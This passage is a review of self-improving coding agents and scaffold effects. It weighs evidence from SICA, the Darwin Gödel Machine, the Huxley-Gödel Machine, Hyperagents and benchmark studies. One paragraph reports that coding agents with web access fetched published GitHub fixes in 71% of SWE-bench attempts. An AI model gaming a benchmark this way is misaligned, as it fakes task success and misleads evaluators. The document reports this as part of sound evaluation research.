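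A memorised fix would help the first version of an agent as well as the last, since both use the same model weights. Contamination therefore casts more doubt on the final scores than on the gains. Some of the gains could still come from applying memorised fixes more reliably instead of solving more problems, because better editing tools make it easier to enter a fix correctly in the right file.

The DGM's 200 SWE-bench tasks also come from only three of the benchmark's 12 Python projects, and about three quarters are from one of them, the web framework Django.

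Scores from different groups are not directly comparable either. Epoch AI, a research organisation, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and reports that model scores in its own tests rose significantly in February 2026, after it upgraded its scaffold, test environment and token limits. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists several later systems with scores between 71% and 78%, and marks the SICA and DGM results with an asterisk. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites two later results on a 60-task subset, 56.7% and 78.3%, from systems that used other models. Those figures are higher than SICA's 53% and the DGM's 50%, but because the models and tasks differ, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from better self-improvement.

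## Whether any of these systems became better at improving itself

SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine both ended with agents that solved many more coding tasks than the ones they started with. Such a gain doesn't show that a system got better at improving itself, because it fits three different claims:

- **A better solution:** the system produced a prompt, program or agent that scores higher on its task.
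- **A better improver:** the system produced something that improves solutions more than the original improver does.
- **A better improver of improvers:** when both work on the same improver, the system's latest version turns it into a better one than the original version does.

Gains can compound only if the system gets better at improving its own ability to improve. A better file-editing tool, for example, can make an agent better at improving itself. But if the tool doesn't help the agent come up with the next useful tool, progress speeds up once and then continues at the new rate.

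### Why a rising score is not enough

Suppose a starting agent scores 40% and no scaffold can take its model above 70%. An unchanging improver that closes 20% of the remaining gap each round raises the score to 46%, 50.8% and 54.6% over three rounds. An improver that gets better, closing 20% of the gap, then 25%, then 30%, raises it to 46%, 52% and 57.4%. In both cases, the gains are smaller by the third round. The final scores differ by less than three points, while a single score on 50 tasks has a standard deviation of about seven points.

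More precise scores would not show whether the improver got better, because nobody knows the highest achievable score. If it were 100%, an unchanging improver that started from 40% and closed 10% of the remaining gap each round would produce scores of 46%, 51.4% and 56.3%. These are within about a point of the scores for the improver that gets better.

### An equal-budget test

A direct test of whether a system became better at improving itself would give its first and latest improvers the same starting program, model and number of model calls, then score their results on tasks the search never used. The latest improver is better if its results are consistently better over repeated trials.

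Researchers can test whether a system has become better at improving improvers by having its first and latest versions each rewrite the same improver. The two rewritten improvers then work on the same ordinary programs, again with equal budgets, and the better rewrite is the one whose resulting programs score better.

Each condition rules out another explanation. Extra calls allow more attempts, a stronger model writes better code with any scaffold, and a better initial program gives a head start.

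None of the experiments described so far meets all these conditions, but some come closer than others:

- **Promptbreeder:** Rewriting the mutation-prompts added only 1.7 points in the hate-speech ablation, which is weak evidence of a better improver.
- **STOP:** The transfer table comes close to the test, but the improved improver made three times as many attempts as the first, so it may not search any better.
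- **Meta Agent Search:** The designer never changes, so the method aims only at better solutions.
- **Gödel Agent:** The Game of 24 case study establishes a better solution, but it doesn't compare the agent's rewritten improvement process with the original one.
- **SICA:** The rising curve establishes a better solution. Without a run in which the first version did all the editing, it can't show how much the later versions' editing contributed.
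- **The Darwin Gödel Machine:** This system did have such a run, and it finished 11 points lower on SWE-bench. That is evidence of a better improver, although the full system's run cost about twice as much.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

A search can also evaluate a self-modification by what happens after it. Ren and colleagues trace this idea to Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm from the 1990s. At each checkpoint, the algorithm undoes self-modifications that did not lead to a higher long-term rate of reward.

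Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, apply a related idea to coding agents. Schmidhuber is one of the authors. The other part of the name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley and his work on clades, where a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) rates an agent by the test results of its whole clade:

rating = tasks passed by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

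Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants pass 9 of 30, while agent B passes 8 of 20 and its descendants pass 21 of 30. A search based on each agent's own score favors A, by 60% to 40%. HGM favors B, because B and its descendants together pass 29 of 50 tasks, compared with 21 for A and its descendants.

To choose which agent to modify next, HGM draws a random number for each agent from a range of plausible success rates for its clade. The agent with the highest number produces the next child. A clade with few results has a wide range, so HGM sometimes picks its agent over one with a higher rating. As the budget runs out, the ranges narrow and the search concentrates on the best clades.

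HGM also separates creating agents from testing them. SICA and the DGM test each new agent on a batch of tasks straight away, whereas HGM chooses one agent and one task at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. It creates a new agent only when the number of agents is no larger than N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents.

### How well a score predicts an agent's descendants

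Wang and colleagues measured how well each method's rating of an agent predicted the highest score among its descendants, not counting the agent itself. For HGM, they also left the agent's own results and the branch containing the best descendant out of the rating, since it would otherwise have included some of the results it was meant to predict.

The table gives correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the weighted figures, ratings based on more tests count more.

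| Rating | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score (SICA) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Agent's own score (DGM) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Clade's results (HGM) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score accounts for only 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score, based on the squares of the weighted correlations. Wang and colleagues call this weak relationship the "Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch". It undermines the assumption behind SICA and the DGM that selecting agents for their coding scores also selects good self-improvers.

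The evidence has several weaknesses. Each method's correlation appears to come from its own search, and so from a different set of agents. SICA's SWE-bench run began to fail repeatedly after 360 tests. SICA tests each agent on all 60 tasks, so its correlation there probably rests on about six agents. HGM's advantage over SICA on SWE-bench is also much smaller without the weighting (0.51 to 0.44).

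Noise could explain part of the mismatch. A score from ten tasks can easily be 15 points too high or too low, which weakens its correlation with anything else. A clade's rating pools the results of several agents, so it could predict better simply because it uses more data.

The best descendant's score is also an imperfect measure of editing skill. Children inherit most of their parent's code, so a good coding agent that edits badly may still have high-scoring children. An agent with many descendants has more chances for one of them to score well by luck. Measuring editing skill separately would require every agent to edit the same program, as in the equal-budget test.

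### HGM against SICA and the DGM

Wang and colleagues then ran all three searches from the same starting agent, with the same models and up to 800 tests each. The table shows accuracy in per cent and the processor time each search reserved.

| Method | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Hours | Polyglot | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | – | 20.3 | – |
| SICA | 50.0 | did not finish | 25.4 | 572 |
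| DGM | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

HGM came first on both benchmarks, but its lead over the DGM on SWE-bench was only two tasks out of 60. The table gives one result per method and no margin of error, so chance could easily explain a lead of that size. The time saving is much larger, but part of it comes from running many tests and modifications in parallel, which doesn't depend on how HGM rates agents.

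The limit of 800 tests also excludes the model calls that write new agents. SICA could create at most about 13 agents within that limit, compared with about 55 for HGM, so HGM may have had far more attempts at self-modification.

In a longer search with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, HGM raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that were not part of the search, the final agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its starting version. SWE-agent, a hand-built scaffold, scored 39.6% with the same model and solved one task fewer than HGM's agent.

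These experiments compare search methods, and the gains on new tasks are evidence of a better solution. They don't include a run in which the starting agent does all the editing, so they can't show whether HGM's later agents were better improvers. HGM also doesn't change the rule its designers wrote for choosing which agent to modify.

Wang and colleagues found one agent that had changed how it modifies itself. It made several rounds of changes within a single self-modification step, though nobody had instructed it to. Showing whether this made the agent better at improving itself would require a separate comparison.

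"Huxley-Gödel Machine" also proves a theorem that connects HGM to Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine. A program could make the same choices as a Gödel machine if it had the expected score of the best agent that each clade (an agent and its descendants) would eventually produce. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use none of the budget and every self-modification uses the same amount. HGM estimates those expected scores from the average results so far, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its choices are optimal.

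### Hyperagents: an editable improvement procedure

HGM changes how a search chooses the next agent to modify. *Hyperagents*, whose lead author also led the work on the DGM, addresses how an agent decides what to change. In the DGM, a fixed procedure makes this decision, using instructions that suit only coding agents.

Outside coding, too, an agent can score higher on its task without getting better at improving itself. *Hyperagents* gives the example of an agent that gets better at writing poetry but not necessarily at editing its own code.

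A hyperagent is a single editable program with two parts. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent modifies the whole program, including itself. The first meta agent has tools for running commands and editing files, and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. It can also read earlier agents' results. The full system, called DGM-H, keeps the DGM's archive and uses a similar rule for choosing parents.

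DGM-H raised the score on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search from 14.0% to a median of 34.0% across five runs. The DGM had reached 38.0%. Editing the improvement procedure therefore brought no visible advantage in coding, although DGM-H did about as well as the DGM without instructions written for coding.

The differences were larger in two other subjects. One was predicting whether conferences had accepted or rejected 100 research papers. The other was writing reward functions, which are formulas that score a simulated robot's movements while it learns. The agents practised on making a four-legged robot walk and were tested on making it raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs of 100 iterations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

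| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| First meta agent does all the editing | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| DGM with instructions adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.348 |

DGM-H did significantly better than the version in which the first meta agent did all the editing. Its lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant in either subject.

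Guessing whether a paper was accepted should be right about half the time, so a score of 0 means that the scoring program could not read the agent's answers. *Hyperagents* attributes the starting agent's score to its output format rather than a lack of ability. When the first meta agent did the editing, most runs apparently never fixed the format in 100 iterations. The 0.71 gap therefore comes from both fixing the format and judging papers better.

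### Testing the meta agent by itself

*Hyperagents* includes an experiment close to the equal-budget test for a better improver. The researchers tried hyperagents evolved in the paper-review and robot runs on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. The grader reads a problem, a proposed solution and grading guidelines, then chooses one of four marks.

They measured "improvement@50", which works as follows:

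1. Choose a meta agent and keep it unchanged.
2. Give it a task agent to improve.
3. Let it produce 50 new task agents, each a modification of the original or one of its descendants.
4. Pick the best by its validation score and subtract the original agent's test score from its test score.

They also tested the two parts of the hyperagent separately. The table gives medians over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

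| Meta agent | Starting task agent | Improvement@50 |
|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0.00 (0.00–0.13) |
| First | Evolved | 0.10 (0.00–0.56) |
| Evolved | First | 0.62 (0.55–0.66) |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.63 (0.54–0.63) |

The first and third rows use the same starting task agent, models and number of iterations, and differ only in the meta agent. Nearly all the benefit came from the evolved meta agent, even though it had developed on other subjects. None of the earlier systems produced evidence this strong of a better improver.

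However, the budgets were not fully equal. Each iteration allows one opportunity to produce a new agent, but an evolved meta agent can make more model calls within it, up to a time limit. The paper lists a comparison with matched compute as future work.

The starting task agent's answers were unreadable here too, so it scored 0. ProofAutoGrader, a hand-written grader, scored 0.67 on the same test. Most of the 0.62 gain might therefore come from returning a readable mark and using a sensible grading prompt. The experiment would have been a harder test if the starting task agent had already given usable answers.

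The evolved meta agents had added tools to track their work, such as a record of scores and a memory for notes. According to one note from a paper-review run, an overcorrection in generation 65 had led generation 66 to accept 94% of papers, and accuracy had fallen to 52%, from 61% in generation 64. The next version had stricter criteria for rejection. Records like this could help in any subject, which may be why the skill transferred. But an engineer could add them to the first meta agent by hand, so this could be a one-off gain.

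The researchers ran a similar test with agents from the hand-adapted DGM and found a median improvement of 0. They conclude that the DGM doesn't learn a transferable skill of improving agents. But the test kept the DGM's fixed way of writing instructions, which may have limited any agent, and it gives little evidence about coding, which the DGM was designed for.

### Whether the improvements compound

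In a further experiment, the meta agents could continue to modify themselves while they worked on the grading task. After 200 iterations, runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached a median score of 0.64, compared with 0.61 for runs that began with the original hyperagent. The difference is equivalent to three of the 100 test problems and is not statistically significant.

*Hyperagents* presents this result as support for the possibility of compounding, but a head start for the evolved hyperagents would explain the scores at least as well. Compounding should have widened their lead, yet the original hyperagents had nearly caught up by the end. The evolved meta agents had also already reached 0.63 after 50 iterations without modifying themselves.

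The experiment may have been unable to detect compounding, because both groups finished close to ProofAutoGrader's 0.67. If scores much above that are hard to reach with the same model, even a rapidly improving meta agent would have had little room to pull ahead. The paper similarly says that gains are harder to make at higher scores.

Neither experiment directly measures whether a meta agent became better at improving meta agents, because improvement@50 scores only task agents. A direct test would have the first and the evolved meta agent each rewrite the same third meta agent, then compare the improvement@50 of the two rewritten versions. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that its results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, which the paper suggests may be because the tasks and scoring were fixed.

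In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also let the system rewrite its rule for choosing parents, which at first picked them at random. In every run, the agents soon devised rules that combined an agent's score with a bonus for having few children. With the editable rule, the average score across paper review and robot rewards was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the hand-designed rule. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment gives no evidence that the editable rule beat the hand-designed one.

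Other researchers have since adopted the hyperagent design. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which one agent edits its own instructions and those of a second agent, which writes optimization algorithms. They report that the resulting algorithms beat the best existing ones on three kinds of problem. This is evidence that the system produced better algorithms, but it doesn't show whether the agent that edits itself also became better at making improvements.

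## How much a scaffold can add to an unchanged model

The searches that levelled off may have reached the limits of their models. In all these systems the model's weights stay the same, so a scaffold can only change the text the model receives and choose among its outputs. On this argument, the frozen model limits how much rewriting the scaffold can achieve.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of independent attempts. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

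1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

A scaffold that only retries raises the success rate from 20% to 89% if a reliable checker, such as a complete set of tests for a program, picks out the correct attempt. The model could already produce the right answer, and the scaffold makes it do so more reliably.

This calculation covers a single problem. If a model scores 20% on a whole benchmark because it solves every problem one time in five, ten checked attempts at each problem would raise its score to 89%, but the score would stay at 20% if the model always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the rest.

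Without a checker, the scaffold might take a vote, but this fails if one wrong answer is more common than the right one, and more attempts make the result worse. Suppose the model gives the right answer 20% of the time, a particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. In a vote among 40 answers, the right one beats that wrong one only about 15% of the time, and among 400 it almost never does.

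More attempts don't help if the model never finds the answer. They help little if it finds the answer once in a million attempts, since 1,000 attempts would then have about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

A scaffold can also raise the 20%, as chain-of-thought prompting did for PaLM. The bound is therefore what the model could do with the best possible prompts, which nobody knows. A score with any one scaffold shows only that the model can do at least that well.

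### Calculation and specialist knowledge

Meta Agent Search gained more on MGSM and DROP than on MMLU and GPQA, and Gödel Agent's gains followed the same pattern. Hu and colleagues suggest that Meta Agent Search's gains differed because a scaffold can correct miscalculations but can't supply missing knowledge, which fits the bound. A model may not repeat an arithmetic slip on the next attempt, but if it doesn't know a fact, it guesses or repeats the same misconception.

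In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a plain vote raised GPT-3.5's MGSM score only from 28.0% to 28.2%, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Scattered mistakes can't have been the model's main problem, so the larger gains probably came from other changes, such as better prompts, checks or answer formats.

### What tools add

The bound applies only to the model's contribution, because a scaffold can also call programs, search engines or other models. Gödel Agent's solver for the Game of 24 reached its score without using a model.

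*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) formally compares the same model with and without access to an external function. With access, the model can still write anything it could write without access, because it doesn't have to call the function. But suppose a solution needs an m-bit output from the function that the model can't work out for itself. Without access, the model has to guess the output, and succeeds with probability 2^−m. For 32 bits, that is about one chance in 4.3 billion, whereas a single call to the function returns the right output.

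Outside resources can also supply the answer itself. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared coding scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified and at first gave the agents web access. In 71% of the attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked network access.

The model's limits still matter in a self-improving system, because the model has to write the tool or recognise that it needs one. STOP's performance declined with GPT-3.5 because the model couldn't reliably write its own improvements.

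### GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Players score higher the fewer actions they need compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% for the Standard harness and 99.9% for the Provider Adapter. Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap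 is large at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting. At maximum effort, its run cost $17,332, compared with $26,098 for the Standard harness.

OpenAI had described the likely cause two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an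 interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also support this explanation.

Neither change gave the model a new tool or a hint about the games. Astra's 62.7% therefore reflected the limits of the model and the Standard harness together, and the same weights could score far higher. Part of the gain may come from restoring conditions familiar to the model, since OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view.

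Comparing models' scores across the two scaffolds is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

### Minimal and elaborate coding agents

For coding, an elaborate scaffold now seems to add little to a minimal one. Liu and Han ran seven models in each of three agents. The minimal agent, mini-SWE-agent, can only run shell commands and doesn't shorten its history. The other two, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products with file-editing tools, long instructions and automatic summaries. Liu and Han also repeated some runs with nothing changed to measure how much scores vary by chance.

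Each scaffold came first with some models but not others. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed a median of 13% of task outcomes. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models.

Some pairings of model and scaffold showed larger differences. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the others on the larger set, apparently because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode but didn't solve detectably more tasks.

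Two other comparisons found similarly small average differences:

- Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, used 80 private tasks to compare companies' own scaffolds with a neutral one. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in the neutral one, and GPT-5.5 scored 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in the neutral one.
- Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Solve rates differed by at most 8 points for the same model, while the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40.

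These results are consistent with the gains of SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which started from crude agents and ended about level with hand-built ones. A large gain over a crude scaffold doesn't show that a competent one can be improved much.

### Live-SWE-agent: making tools during a task

SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved an agent before it was used. In *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the agent instead extends itself while working on a task. It starts as mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code. Its first prompt includes instructions for making tools, which are scripts the agent can run. After each step, the model receives a short reminder to consider whether a new tool would help.

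In one task, the model wrote an editing tool that warns if the text to be replaced isn't in the file. The standard shell command for such edits reports success even when it has changed nothing. In another task, the model wrote a program to display the library catalogue records used as test data. The agent doesn't keep its tools for the next task, and the prompts and main loop never change.

Xia and colleagues tested several models on SWE-bench Verified, using all 500 tasks for some comparisons and a random 50 for others. The table shows the percentage solved without tool-making (plain mini-SWE-agent) and with it.

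| Model | 50 tasks, without | 50 tasks, with | 500 tasks, without | 500 tasks, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 44.0 | 14.0 | – | – |
| GPT-5-Mini | 60.0 | 58.0 | 59.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5 | 60.0 | 68.0 | 65.0 | 68.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62.0 | 76.0 | 70.6 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 74.2 | 77.4 |

GPT-5-Nano, the weakest model, did far worse with tool-making because it misunderstood the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop. Xia and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more. The 50-task results fit that conclusion, but on the full benchmark GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3 Pro gained the same 3.2 points. The results better support the idea that a model needs some minimum ability to benefit at all.

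The gains on the full benchmark are also small. Liu and Han calculate that single runs on 445 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about five points or more, and all four gains are smaller than that. But all four are in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Live-SWE-agent solved 65.0% of the 60 tasks that Wang and colleagues used to compare self-improving agents, against 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, and did so without hundreds of hours of search. But the two agents started from different scaffolds, so Live-SWE-agent's tool-making may not account for the five extra tasks it solved.

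### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

Scaffold gains seem to change in kind more than they shrink as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists SWE-bench scores from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o, depending on the scaffold, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. A model that already solves most tasks has less room to gain, so the difference between the models is much smaller when measured by failures. Compared with the lowest-scoring scaffold, the best one reduced failures by about 20% for GPT-4o and about 16% for Claude. The Claude range also mixes two versions of the model.

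In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), Fan, Zhang and colleagues removed one part of a scaffold at a time. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Full scaffold | Without a written plan | Shell commands only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 13.6 | 10.2 |
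| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 128B | 68.6 | 69.0 | 45.4 |

The smallest Nemotron model needed both the plan and the ready-made tools. For the largest, the plan cut costs by about 30% without raising the score, and shell commands alone worked better than the full set of tools, at less than half the cost. A model's ability alone doesn't predict how much it needs the tools, since Mistral's model had the highest score with the full scaffold but lost 23 points without the ready-made tools.

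Managing a long history also helps strong models when the history would otherwise overflow the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In Fan and colleagues' tests, it added 35.7 points on average with a 32,000-token window, but only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) used a 20,480-token window and raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169 by shortening old tool results and intervening when the agent stalled or repeated itself. Astra's results show that even one of the strongest models can perform much worse when its scaffold discards its earlier reasoning.

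The clearest evidence that scaffolds don't always matter less as models get stronger comes from GAIA, a benchmark of research and office-style tasks for AI assistants. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. However, the gap between scaffolds was largest for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of three Anthropic models. On the harder questions, it scored 56% with a simple loop and 84% with a scaffold that gave it separate planning, acting and reviewing roles. These scores exclude attempts affected by a software fault.

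The simple loop also had different tools, including a web browser instead of web search. A third scaffold, which made a plan and then followed it, had the same tools as the scaffold with separate roles and helped Opus about as much. The tools could therefore account for much of the 28-point gap. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, and a written plan or a reviewer may add less when a model already reasons at length before acting.
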